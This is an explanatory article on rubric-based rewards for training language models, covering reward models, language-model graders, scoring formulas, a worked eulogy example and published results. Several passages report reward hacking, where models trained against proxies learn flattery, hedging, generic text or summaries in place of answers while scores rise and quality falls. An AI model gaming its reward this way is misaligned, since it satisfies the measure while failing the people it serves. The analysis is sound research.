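# Rubric-based rewards for open-ended tasks and what is lost when judgment becomes a checklist

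## Training a language model on tasks without an answer key

Developers use rubric-based rewards to train language models on tasks that have no answer key. They write down, in ordinary sentences, what a good answer should contain and what it should avoid. A second language model checks each answer against that list, and training pushes the first model toward answers that meet more of the criteria. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) dates the method's rise to late 2024 and 2025. Automatic checks were then proving useful for training models in mathematics and programming, and developers wanted something similar for prompts whose answers no program could check.

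### How a score changes a model

A language model first learns to predict the next word across a large body of text. At this stage it can continue a passage but makes a poor assistant. In Lambert's example, a model completes a sentence about the American president in 2006 with the right name, then runs on into executive orders, plant breeders' rights and the calendar of 2009. So developers next train the model to imitate good answers to questions, which somebody has to write. The stage that usually follows, reinforcement learning, needs only a score for the model's own answers. This is useful because, for many tasks, people find it easier to recognize a good answer than to produce one.

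The stage repeats the same steps, often for thousands of batches of prompts. The model in training, usually called the policy, writes several answers to each prompt, which differ because it picks its words partly at random. A scoring procedure gives each answer a number, called the reward. The training program then adjusts the policy's parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its behavior) to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

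Each adjustment multiplies two quantities:

Δθ ∝ A · ∇ log π(y | x)

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the policy gives answer y to prompt x, and ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction to move the parameters θ to make that answer more likely. The advantage, A, is how far the answer's reward is above or below the average. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) takes that average over several answers to the same prompt. The formula does not include the reasons an answer scored well.

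If every answer to a prompt gets the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. Lambert reports that many developers of reasoning models therefore keep only the problems that the starting model solves between 20 and 80 percent of the time. The reward also usually covers the answer as a whole, so an excellent paragraph and the padding after it receive the same advantage.

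### Where the score comes from

The simplest source of reward is an automatic check. If a model is asked for the sum of the primes below 20, a few lines of code can extract the final number from its answer, compare it with 77, and return 1 or 0. For a programming task, the check runs the model's code on inputs with known correct outputs. Lambert's team named this method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and he credits OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 as the first models successfully trained with it. Most developers who train this way don't use a learned scorer because, according to Lambert, a model in these domains is unlikely to increase its reward without also getting better at the task.

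An automatic check measures very little, though. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on rubrics, points out that a model gets the same reward for a right answer whether its reasoning was sound or bad. Many prompts also have no reference answer to check against. Lambert contrasts the primes with a request to explain opportunity cost, where a scorer has to weigh clarity, accuracy, completeness and helpfulness, and many different explanations might be fine. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey with the same title as Lambert's book, adds that even a reliable check usually leaves out tone and style.

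A reward model gets at those qualities through human preferences. People read two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, many thousands of times over, and developers train a second model to predict the picks. The standard version gives each answer a score r and assumes that only the gap between two scores matters:

P(a person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

Two answers with equal scores are equally likely to be chosen. If answer A leads by one point, it wins about 73 times in 100, and if it leads by two points, about 88. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit people's choices. The reward model can then score new answers without human input.

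In principle, a reward model can score anything that people can compare, including poems. Lambert prints two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, one from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and one from GPT-4o, and asks which is better. Most readers will have a preference, but there is no correct answer to check it against. The reward model gives a score without reasons, and the score reflects whatever correlated with people's choices. Lambert mentions length, formatting habits and flattery, which are not signs of quality. Human comparisons are also expensive, and he treats a contract of about $500,000 for preference data as small.

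The third source is a language model that scores answers by following instructions in a prompt. Papers call it a judge or a verifier, but grader is the plainer word. In one early and influential version, the grader's instructions are to compare two answers on helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and to disregard their length and order. The grader returns one overall judgment of which answer is better, without scoring those qualities separately.

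A language model grader can judge a legal memo or a sonnet at a small fraction of the price of a human rater, but Lambert cites work that found such graders inconsistent and partial to their own answers over those of other models. His rule of thumb is that human preference data has high noise and low bias, while language model judgments have low noise and high bias. Bias is the bigger problem for training, because noise tends to cancel out over thousands of examples, while the policy is rewarded every time it satisfies the grader's bias.

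### Two ways to lack an answer key

Researchers commonly divide tasks into verifiable and non-verifiable ones. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026), a paper on what reinforcement learning adds to a language model, gives the usual definitions. A task is verifiable if a definitive ground truth exists to measure the answer against, as with a mathematical solution or a working program, and non-verifiable if the criteria are subjective, as with aesthetics or creativity. The split is convenient, but it leaves out tasks whose right answer is slow or costly to find.

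Medical diagnosis is a good example of a hard-to-verify task. A diagnosis is right or wrong regardless of what anyone thinks of the write-up, but the confirming test may take weeks, require surgery, or never happen, so no training program can use it to check each of many thousands of answers.

Writing a eulogy, by contrast, is an evaluative task. Its success consists in being judged good by the people who hear it, or by people with good judgment about such speeches, rather than in a hidden fact that a test could reveal. Facts still matter, since a eulogy that gets the dead woman's name wrong has failed, but accuracy alone doesn't make it good.

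Many tasks can be only partly checked against facts. In a product review, the price and battery life are either correct or not, while the review's fairness and usefulness to a buyer are matters of judgment. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) call such tasks partially verifiable. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, they built a training method for those that combine images and text. Their system handles the criteria one at a time. If code can check a criterion, a language model extracts the relevant detail from the answer and code checks it. A grader assesses the remaining criteria.

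The two kinds of task are worth separating because a scoring mistake means something different in each. If a grader approves a confident but wrong diagnosis, a later test could expose the error, and a doctor could then say what the grader should have looked for. When two readers disagree about a eulogy, perhaps neither is mistaken. *Rewarding Creativity* (2026), a paper on training models to write stories, lists low agreement among raters as a persistent drawback of human evaluation, along with its cost and slowness. Some of that disagreement is presumably carelessness, but some is probably real difference in taste, which more information wouldn't remove. A method's success on diagnoses is therefore only weak evidence that it will work on eulogies.

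### Rubrics as a tool for both

The two kinds of task still have enough in common to explain why researchers use rubrics for both. *RARE* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists three properties that many open-ended tasks share: no automatic check of overall quality, several requirements to satisfy at once, and more than one valid response. A medical consultation and a eulogy can both have these properties.

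Rubrics come from education, where teachers use them to turn a vague sense of what makes a good essay into criteria that different markers can apply in the same way. Chen and colleagues adapt the idea to language models, defining a rubric as a structured set of explicit criteria, written in natural language, that a grader can check independently of one another. The rubric reward is the number that the training program computes from the criteria an answer meets.

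Lambert reprints a prompt-specific rubric for a request from a museum curator who wants five obscure artifacts for an exhibit on ancient mysteries. The rubric has ten criteria. One requires exactly five distinct artifacts, which is easy to check. Another requires a different culture and period for each, which takes some knowledge to check but has a right answer. A third requires "a sense of intrigue and mystery" in keeping with the exhibit, so the grader still has to exercise taste, though on a narrower question. The rubric labels all three as hard rules. The label evidently marks how much a criterion matters, not how firmly anyone can check it.

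Splitting the judgment into separate criteria helps with training. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) explains that a single pass-or-fail verdict on a complicated prompt is often noisy, and can give the same mark to an answer that misses one requirement as to an answer that misses most of them. Separate criteria allow partial credit, which creates the differences in reward between answers that the policy needs in order to learn.

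Rubrics can also cover tasks that have an answer key. *Co-Evolving Policy and Rubric via Capability Awareness for Open-Ended Generation* (2026) notes in its mathematical setup that a rubric whose only criterion is a yes-or-no test of correctness is equivalent to an ordinary automatic check. In principle, then, the same kind of reward can be used for everything from arithmetic to funeral speeches. The hope is that it also works in practice across that range.

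### Proxies and Goodharting

Any reward for open-ended work is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people want. Proxies are unavoidable and often harmless, but problems start when someone optimizes for them.

Suppose a phone company pays its support staff by the number of calls they finish in an hour. That number is a reasonable proxy for how much they help customers, and service may well improve for the first month because people stop dawdling. Then the staff discover that the fastest way to finish a difficult call is to transfer it or let the line drop. Calls per hour keep rising while customers get less help. This is Goodharting, in which optimization raises a proxy while the thing it stands for stalls or gets worse. The term is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, whose observation people now usually repeat as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

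Reinforcement learning applies this kind of pressure. Lambert writes that when a training run goes too far, the reward typically keeps climbing while the quality of the answers, by any outside measure, rises for a time and then declines. He distinguishes this from overfitting, in which a model memorizes its training examples and does badly on new ones. Here the policy does get better at earning the reward, on new prompts as well as old ones, and the fault lies in what the reward measures. In early chat models the symptoms were stock openings such as "Certainly!", along with hedging, flattery and constant apology. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), which describes an attempt to learn a reward from expert writing, says that models optimized without a reliable check tend to write fluent but low-quality prose.

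The standard way to limit how far a policy can optimize a bad proxy is to subtract a penalty from the reward. The penalty grows as the policy's word probabilities move away from those of the model it started as. It also slows the optimization of a good proxy, and it doesn't make the proxy more accurate.

It isn't obvious whether rubrics reduce Goodharting or make it worse. Chen and colleagues argue that breaking quality into explicit criteria makes a reward harder to game and lets developers diagnose what went wrong. But later in the same survey, they report a finding that defining what a grader looks for also allows it to ignore everything else. Both effects could easily be real. Suppose a eulogy rubric has criteria for the person's name, a specific memory, some comfort for the family and a fitting close. A policy could learn to supply all four and still write speeches that would suit almost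 anyone. Perhaps a longer or better list would rule these out, or perhaps any written list captures only part of good judgment, and a policy would learn to satisfy it with equally generic speeches.

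## How a rubric becomes a reward

### From principles to checklists

Written principles were used in training before checklists were. Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) kept human comparisons for helpfulness but used a language model's comparisons for harmlessness. According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the model read two answers and a principle drawn at random from a written constitution, then picked the better answer. Its choices were used to train a reward model, as human choices would have been.

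Principles of this kind are broad. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) point out that an instruction to choose the less harmful answer leaves the definition of harm to the model. They wanted closer control over how a model refuses unsafe requests, which human raters hadn't given them either. When raters ranked answers to requests about self-harm, some favored the ones with an American suicide hotline number, which is no help to someone in another country.

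So they broke a sample safety policy into yes-or-no statements about an answer, for example that it contains a short apology, or that it criticizes the user's morals. A grader reads the answer and estimates the probability φ that each statement is true. The training program then adds a weighted sum of these probabilities to the score from an ordinary reward model:

R_total = R_reward model + Σ wᵢ φᵢ

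For each prompt, a model wrote several answers of known rank, such as a perfect refusal, two flawed refusals and an answer that supplied the forbidden content. The researchers then fitted the weights so that the reward put these answers in the right order, rather than setting the weights by hand. On a combined measure of safety and usefulness, the method scored 97.1, against 91.7 for a baseline trained on human feedback. The choice of grader mattered a lot, since the largest agreed with the researchers' own labels 94 percent of the time and the smallest only 44 percent. Refusals also suit the method unusually well because, unlike eulogies, they have a policy document that settles in advance what a good one looks like.

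Meanwhile, researchers who evaluate models were also grading with rubrics. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, cite LLM-Rubric (2024), a method for scoring texts on several written dimensions, and Prometheus, a grader trained on customized scoring rubrics. Shan and Shao treat a constitution and a rubric as the same thing at different levels of detail. A constitution sets out what matters before anyone has seen the prompt, and a rubric does so for a particular prompt.

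In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) brought prompt-specific rubrics into reinforcement learning. They had language models write a rubric for each of about 40,000 medical and scientific questions, and used an answer's score on the rubric as the reward. Later papers usually treat their formula as standard.

### Writing the criteria

In an invented example, a family asks for a eulogy for a bus driver who hated fuss. The rubric has five criteria: the eulogy names his job, tells a specific anecdote, includes sensory detail, acknowledges grief, and ends on an uplifting line. All five are presence criteria, which an answer meets by including something. An answer would meet an absence criterion by avoiding a fault, such as a false claim about his life. Although the rubric was written for this prompt, it would suit almost any eulogy, and it omits his dislike of fuss, the one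 thing the family said about his character.

A generic rubric applies the same criteria to every prompt. Gunjal and colleagues tried one with four criteria (roughly, that the answer is correct, complete, concise and useful). It did worse than the prompt-specific rubrics, they think because it missed what each question required. Many rubrics mix shared and specific criteria. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, uses 30 yes-or-no criteria for each case. Some cover safety and communication and recur across cases, while others concern the particular patient and make up a larger share in complicated cases. The designers chose 30 after a pilot in which shorter lists missed core content and longer ones spread the assessment over minor details.

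Gunjal and colleagues also ask that a grader be able to check each criterion by itself, without outside knowledge. For a medical question, this means putting the answer in the criterion. One of their prompts is about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis over the first four hours, and one criterion requires a clear recommendation of about 150 mEq (milliequivalents, a unit of dose). A grader without medical knowledge can check that. The bus driver's eulogy has no equivalent fact to put in a criterion. The grader has to decide what counts as a specific anecdote, and the criterion doesn't cover whether the anecdote is any good.

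In published research, language models usually write the rubrics. Gunjal and colleagues used GPT-4o for the medical rubrics and o3-mini for the scientific ones. They gave each model the question and a reference answer and told it to write 7 to 20 criteria, each with a short title, a one-sentence description and a weight. The rubrics average 7.5 criteria, so the models usually wrote close to the minimum. The reference answer supplies expertise that the model might lack. In the medical tests, rubrics written by a model with a reference answer trained policies about as well as human-written ones, while rubrics written without a reference did worse.

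Human authors cost much more. AI companies often find them through intermediaries such as Mercor, which has a roster of tens of thousands of experts. *This doctor is training AI to do her job*, Gold's February 2026 report for CNN, describes the process there. Experts write a rubric after consulting others in their field, then use it to grade a model's answers. One of them, Alice Chiao, used to teach emergency medicine at Stanford. She asks models questions from her years of practice, phrased as a patient or physician would ask them, and steps in when an answer seems misleading, alarmist or unsafe. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, told Gold that the company pays its experts more than $1 million a day in total.

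In May 2026, CBS News' *Workers are getting paid to teach AI how to do their jobs* reported that Mercor's training jobs pay $105 an hour on average, and up to $350 for expertise in psychiatry. At the average rate, the 20,000 medical rubrics in *Rubrics as Rewards* would cost about $1 million if each took an expert half an hour. Workers sign non-disclosure agreements, and the job postings typically don't name the AI developer, which is presumably one reason outsiders see so few of the rubrics behind commercial models.

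The recruits include people whose work is mostly a matter of taste. CBS News interviewed Robin Palmer, a screenwriter who spends 30 hours a week teaching chatbots to write. She looks at structure, characterization and clunky transitions, which would convert fairly easily into criteria. Comedy has gone less well. Foody told Gold that Mercor hired comedians from the *Harvard Lampoon*, a student humor magazine, to write jokes and rubrics to make a model funnier, but found that people disagree about what is funny. He wants experts who know how humor varies from place to place. That might help with differences between countries, but even people from the same town can disagree about a joke.

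### Grading

Experts can grade answers themselves when people do the work, but reinforcement learning needs too many verdicts for that. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) studied rubric rewards in medicine, science, writing and dialogue, using training runs of 300 steps, with 64 prompts per step and 8 answers per prompt. That makes 153,600 answers per run, each to be checked against a list of criteria. Developers therefore often choose a small, cheap grader, such as the GPT-4o-mini that Gunjal and colleagues used.

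The simplest method is to give the grader the prompt, the answer and one criterion, and ask for a yes or a no. Developers also put several criteria in one request to save money; the experiments for *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) used up to four. Yu and colleagues use code for the criteria that code can check. They also show the grader only the material it needs for each criterion, so that the policy has fewer shortcuts to exploit.

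*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) gives an informal argument for judging one criterion at a time. Suppose a grader picks the better of two answers using a whole rubric with K equally weighted criteria. A difference on any one criterion is weighted by 1/K and mixed with the differences on all the others. The information the verdict carries about that criterion then shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/K², to about a twenty-fifth with five criteria. The verdict also doesn't indicate which criterion decided the comparison, so the policy doesn't get that information.

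Several graders can also vote. *AsymmetryZero* (2026), an evaluation framework, has a panel of models judge each criterion and passes it only on a strict majority, so a tie fails. It also records where the graders disagreed, which helps identify badly worded criteria.

A yes-or-no verdict gives a vivid anecdote the same score as a barely adequate one. A graded verdict can separate them, and Mu and colleagues used one that is easy to obtain, the grader's own probability that an answer meets the criterion. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) identifies two problems with graded verdicts. Confident graders give probabilities close to 0 or 1, so the graded verdict is often nearly binary. Also, the gap between the scores for meeting and missing a criterion can vary across criteria, even when the grader judges them all correctly. Suppose a grader gives 0.9 for a good anecdote and 0.1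 for a missing one, but only 0.6 and 0.4 for sensory detail. The gaps are 0.8 and 0.2, so the anecdote counts four times as much even though the rubric weights the two criteria equally.

### From verdicts to one number

Gunjal and colleagues call the standard method explicit aggregation. The grader judges each criterion separately, and the program computes a weighted average of the verdicts:

r = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ

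Here cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets criterion j and 0 if it doesn't, and wⱼ is the criterion's weight. Dividing by the total weight keeps long and short rubrics on the same scale from 0 to 1. Training used one weight per category in place of the weights in the dataset: 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one and 0.3 for an optional one.

The bus driver's rubric uses the same three values. Naming his job and telling an anecdote are worth 1.0 each, sensory detail and acknowledging grief 0.7 each, and the uplifting line 0.3, for a total of 3.7. Suppose the policy writes a plain eulogy. It gives his route and his thirty years on it, and tells how he once drove a forgotten purse back to its owner after his shift and asked her not to mention it. The eulogy suits a man who hated fuss, but it meets only the first two criteria, so its reward is 2.0/3.7, or 0.54.

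Faults need a slightly different formula. In the bicarbonate rubric, the six positive criteria have weights that add up to 22, and there is also a pitfall with a weight of −1. If the program divided by the sum of all the weights, a perfect answer would score 22/21, which is more than full marks. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* gives the usual fix, which is to divide by the positive weights alone and cut off anything outside the range from 0 to 1:

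r = clip₀¹( Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ_{wⱼ>0} wⱼ )

A perfect answer now scores 1, and an answer that meets every positive criterion but also commits the fault scores 21/22, or about 0.95. The formula only works if a verdict of 1 on a negative criterion means that the fault is present, which is the convention in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*. This is easy to get backwards. In a chemistry rubric from *Rubrics as Rewards*, a criterion with weight −1 says that the answer "must not incorrectly assume" something about ionic compounds. A grader that took this literally would mark the criterion as met when an answer avoided the error, and the answer would lose a point. In their own training runs, Gunjal and colleagues avoided negative weights by phrasing pitfalls positively ("The response avoids misinformation") and giving each a weight of 0.9.

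An answer can make up for a deduction elsewhere. If the bus driver's rubric deducted 1.0 for making a fuss of him, a eulogy that met all five of the other criteria would still score 2.7/3.7, or 0.73, well ahead of the plain one. A veto is stricter. *CARE* (2026) multiplies the ordinary reward by the verdict on each of a few hard constraints, which it uses to block gaming:

r_veto = r × Π sₖ

Each sₖ is 1 if the answer respects constraint k and 0 if it doesn't, so one violation reduces the whole reward to zero. *V-Rubrics* (2026) uses a similar rule for questions about images, where a confirmed pitfall cancels the credit for the answer and for every positive criterion. A veto also makes grading mistakes more harmful, since one wrong verdict can reduce a good answer's reward to zero. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes an intermediate rule, in which a small group of criteria earns credit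 only if the answer meets all of them and avoids a stated failure.

It is unclear how much the exact weights matter. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) kept the criteria and verdicts fixed, changed only the weighting and grouping, and found no consistent improvement. But it tested rubrics for evaluation, where no policy is learning to exploit the formula. In training on medical tasks, Gunjal and colleagues also saw little difference when they dropped the importance labels, but *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports large effects from how criteria are combined.

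The main alternative to a formula is implicit aggregation, in which the grader sees the entire rubric at once and returns a single score:

r = f(x, y, {d₁, …, dₖ})

Here f is the grader, x the prompt, y the answer and d₁ to dₖ the criteria with their importance labels. Gunjal and colleagues told the grader to consider all the criteria "holistically" and rate the answer from 1 to 10, then converted the rating to a 0-to-1 scale. For comparison, they trained another policy on overall judgments made with almost the same instructions but no rubric.

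With explicit aggregation, a developer can see that the plain eulogy lost points for sensory detail, and can change the weight. But somebody has to choose the weights, and *Rubrics as Rewards* calls fixed sums brittle. With implicit aggregation, the grader can give sensory detail little weight because it hardly matters for this particular man, or it can ignore an essential criterion, and the developer sees only a 7 either way. Implicit aggregation did somewhat better in the paper's medical and scientific tests. Despite the apparent tension, this result is compatible with the argument for judging criteria one at a time, because a single score may be a good measure of the whole answer even if it carries little information about any one criterion.

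### Updating the policy

The program now has to turn the rewards into advantages. The full GRPO formula, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical problems, divides each answer's distance from the group average by the standard deviation, the typical spread of the rewards around that average:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Groups vary in size. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 answers per question, and Gunjal and colleagues used 16.

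Four eulogies are enough for the bus driver example. Besides the plain one, the policy writes one that meets every criterion, with the purse story, the smell of diesel on a winter morning, a passage about the hole he leaves in everyone's heart, and a closing assurance that he is still driving somewhere. Besides the job and the anecdote, the third eulogy includes only sensory detail, and the fourth includes only an acknowledgment of grief.

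| Eulogy | Job (1.0) | Anecdote (1.0) | Sensory detail (0.7) | Grief (0.7) | Uplifting line (0.3) | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | yes | yes | no | no | no | 0.54 | −1.28 |
| Every box ticked | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | 1.00 | +1.53 |
| With sensory detail | yes | yes | yes | no | no | 0.73 | −0.12 |
| With grief | yes | yes | no | yes | no | 0.73 | −0.12 |

The average reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.164, so the plain eulogy's advantage is (0.54 − 0.75)/0.164, or about −1.28. Training makes the elaborate eulogy more likely and the other three less likely, pushing hardest against the plain one. The same advantage applies to the whole answer, so the update also pushes against the plain eulogy's account of the purse, which may be its best part.

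The two essential criteria don't affect this result. All four eulogies name his job and tell an anecdote, so each gets the same 2.0 points for them, and subtracting the average removes those points. Only the three lesser criteria separate the answers, and the plain eulogy meets none of them. *RuACT* (2026) reports how often a criterion failed to separate answers in training a small model on medical prompts. Every answer in the group met the criterion in about 36 percent of cases, and no answer met it in another 25 percent. Changing the weight of such a criterion can't help, because subtracting the average removes a constant of any size. The model was often able to meet the criteria that no answer met. Stating the criterion in the prompt raised the share of answers that met it from 1 percent to 91 percent.

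Dividing by the standard deviation also cancels out a criterion's weight when it is the only one that varies within a group. Suppose all four eulogies were identical except that one ended on an uplifting line. Its advantage would be +1.73, and the others would get −0.58 each, whether the line had a weight of 1.0 or 0.01. That is a larger advantage than the elaborate eulogy received for meeting three extra criteria. Lambert discusses a 2025 proposal to leave out the division. The uplifting line would then earn an advantage of only 0.06, and an essential criterion in the same position would earn 0.20, so the weights would matter again. He notes that this also weakens the signal from hard questions that only a few of the answers get right.

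## The case for rubrics and the results behind it

Developers could avoid most of this work by asking a grader to rate each answer from 1 to 10 and using the rating as the reward. Rubrics have to outperform this method by enough to justify writing tens of thousands of them.

### Why a list might beat a rating

Grading an answer as a whole requires first working out what matters in it. Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) argue in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* that this makes grading harder than necessary. In one of their examples, the task is to translate "Hello how are you doing?" into Spanish. When they asked their grader for an overall score out of 100, it gave full marks to both a correct translation and a jumble of Spanish, English and Chinese fragments. They then asked the same grader two narrower questions, whether the text was in Spanish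 and whether it translated the sentence accurately and completely, and the correct translation got 95 and the jumble got 0. They presumably picked the example to make the point, and most bad answers aren't this bad, but it shows that a grader giving an overall score can miss a fault it detects when asked about it specifically.

A rubric can also give the grader knowledge, as the bicarbonate criterion did by stating the dose. Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues build on this advantage in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, where the grader sees supporting material hidden from the policy. The grader then doesn't have to be a better model than the policy. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) used an unchanged copy of the starting policy as the grader and gave it a rubric that the policy hadn't seen while writing.

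People can also read a rubric, which Chen and colleagues count among its main advantages over an overall judgment. A doctor can find and correct a line in a medical rubric that specifies the wrong dose, whereas a developer has to infer from the policy's behavior that a reward model favors long answers. But only the criteria can be inspected this way. A grader's reasons for deciding that a eulogy contains a specific anecdote can be just as obscure as its reasons for giving the eulogy an overall score of 7.

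If narrower questions are easier to answer, rubrics might also allow a smaller, cheaper model to do the grading. Gunjal and colleagues tested this on 3,027 medical answers that licensed clinicians had approved. They used OpenAI's o3 to write a worse version of each answer, for example by removing a safety warning or making specific advice vague, and had graders of several sizes score both versions. Every grader scored the original higher more often when given a rubric, and the smaller graders improved most.

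Spotting deliberate damage is probably easier than ranking two honest attempts, so their training runs are a better test. With a 7-billion-parameter grader, a policy trained with rubrics scored 26.7 percent on medical questions, compared with 22.0 percent for one trained with direct ratings. With a 14-billion-parameter grader from the same family, the scores were 25.0 and 24.9. The gap was 0.8 points with a 32-billion-parameter grader and 2.6 with GPT-4o-mini. Rubrics apparently helped the weakest grader most, but these results don't show that the benefit shrinks steadily as graders grow.

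### Medical and scientific questions

Gunjal and colleagues presented *Rubrics as Rewards* at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026. In their main experiments, they trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on either the medical or the scientific prompts, about 20,000 of each. They compared their method with direct ratings, the generic rubric, and ratings made against a reference answer.

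The best rubric method beat direct ratings by up to 31 percent on the medical test and by 7 percent on the scientific test, both in relative terms. The 7 percent gain is the better evidence because of how the two tests work.

The medical test was HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations for which clinicians wrote about 48,000 criteria. A language model grader checks each answer against the criteria for that conversation. Gunjal and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the same model that had supplied the rewards in training. The policy must have learned something more general than its own checklists, since GPT-4o wrote the training rubrics and clinicians wrote the test. But if GPT-4o-mini is too generous to a certain kind of answer, the policy could have learned to write that kind of answer and scored higher on the test as a result. The result supports the claim that the answers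 met more of the clinicians' criteria, as judged by GPT-4o-mini, but it doesn't establish that a clinician would have preferred them. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, 2026) reports other experiments in which rubric scores rose while factual correctness, conciseness and overall quality declined.

The scientific test, GPQA-Diamond, consists of difficult multiple-choice questions with known answers. After training on free-form explanations graded by rubric, the model picked the right option more often, averaged over ten runs. A grader's taste in explanations has almost no influence on that score, so rubric training seems to have improved the model's ability to answer scientific questions correctly. However, these questions could have been graded with an answer key instead of a rubric.

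A second experiment helps separate the effect of the rubric from the effect of knowing the answer. The researchers trained on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested on 1,000 others, changing only the source of the training signal.

| Training signal | Score on HealthBench |
|---|---|
| Imitation of expert answers, no reinforcement learning | 20.4% |
| Direct ratings from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
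| Ratings against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubrics that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubrics that people wrote | 34.8% |
| Rubrics that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

The best rubric method is 12 points ahead of direct ratings. Showing the grader a reference answer without a rubric accounts for 7.8 of those points, and turning the same kind of reference into a rubric adds the other 4.2. Much of the apparent benefit of rubrics in medicine may therefore come from telling the grader the right answer, which isn't possible for tasks that have no single right answer, such as writing a eulogy.

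For a task like writing a eulogy, a developer is more likely to have a rubric without a reference answer. These rubrics also did well, scoring 8.1 points more than direct ratings. Gunjal and colleagues write that even their weakest rubric method "significantly surpasses" ratings against a reference, but their table shows a difference of only 0.3 points, which is too small to support a firm conclusion.

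Apparently the same setup, with rubrics that o3-mini wrote from reference answers, scored 35.9 percent in one of the paper's tables and 37.2 percent in another. That 1.3-point difference is larger than the 1.1-point lead of model-written rubrics over human ones, so the lead is no evidence that models write better rubrics. It is still a little surprising that the human rubrics didn't do better, since they came from the same source as the test criteria.

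The choice of model to write the rubrics made a fairly small difference. Without reference answers, GPT-4o's rubrics led to a score of 34.2 percent, and those of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model led to 31.9 percent. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered the score from 37.2 to 34.9 percent, while removing the pitfall criteria left it unchanged. Gunjal and colleagues suspect that a model has trouble anticipating the mistakes a policy will make, so the pitfalls it writes are too vague to penalize much.

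The failure of their generic rubric complicates the argument that separate questions are easier. One of its four criteria is that the response contains correct information. A grader that can't identify the right dose can't judge this any better as a separate item than as part of an overall rating. Splitting up the judgment helps only if the grader can answer the resulting questions.

Implicit aggregation performed better in these tests, which is good evidence for showing a grader a list of criteria but much weaker evidence for replacing its overall judgment with a sum of scores on each criterion.

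### Following instructions

Viswanathan and colleagues studied everyday requests to chatbots, many of which explicitly specify length, format or content. They collected 130,000 requests from real conversations and had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a model about ten times the size of the one being trained, write a checklist of yes-or-no questions for each request.

To write the checklists, the researchers had smaller models answer each request, with varying success, and then had the large model list all the ways an answer could fail. Checklists made this way trained better policies than checklists taken straight from the request, perhaps because a list that only repeats the request adds little. In early runs, the policy sometimes wrote an overview of an answer instead of the answer, so the researchers added a criterion to every checklist requiring the answer to address the request directly and suit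 its context.

For each request, the policy wrote two answers, and the large model scored each answer 25 times on every criterion. The researchers averaged these scores and, where a program also applied, combined the average with its result. They then trained the policy with direct preference optimization, which uses fixed pairs of better and worse answers and doesn't sample new answers repeatedly as GRPO does. The grading took about four days on eight high-end processors, so the result doesn't show that rubrics make a small grader usable.

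| Training signal | IFEval | FollowBench | InFoBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 77.3 | 71.4 | 78.1 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Large grader, no checklist | 75.2 | 70.3 | 76.1 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| Large grader with checklist | 78.6 | 75.3 | 84.1 | 54.6 | 36.2 |
| Skywork reward model | 76.0 | 69.5 | 82.0 | 55.1 | 44.8 |

The second and third rows are the cleanest comparison because they use the same grader and differ only in whether it has a checklist. The policy improved on all five benchmarks with the checklist and got slightly worse on all five without it. This supports the basic argument for rubrics more directly than the medical results do, since it doesn't rely on a reference answer.

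The comparison with reward models is less favorable to checklists than the paper's title suggests. The policy trained with checklists did best on IFEval, FollowBench and InFoBench, which test whether an answer meets stated requirements. But the policy trained with Skywork, a leading reward model, did better on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, where a language model compares whole answers with those of another model. Its lead on AlpacaEval was 8.6 points, or 4.4 after a correction for length. A plausible explanation is that training with checklists teaches a policy to do everything the user asked, while training with a reward model teaches it to write answers that a judge will like as a whole, which matters at least as much in a eulogy.

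None of the five benchmarks used human judges for these results. Only IFEval is scored by code, so it depends least on a grader's opinions, and it showed the smallest gain. That gain of 1.3 points is an average over four scoring methods. On the strictest, which requires an answer to follow every instruction in the prompt exactly, the gain was 0.1 points. Viswanathan and colleagues note that their IFEval scores varied enough from model to model that small differences could be noise. FollowBench and InFoBench, where the gains were larger, resemble the training checklists.

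### Writing and tone

The main early claim that rubrics improve writing comes from *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (Huang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Ant Group and Zhejiang University. They assembled more than 10,000 rubrics, written by people, by language models or by both together, and used them to train Qwen3-30B-A3B, a 30-billion-parameter model, on only about 5,000 examples.

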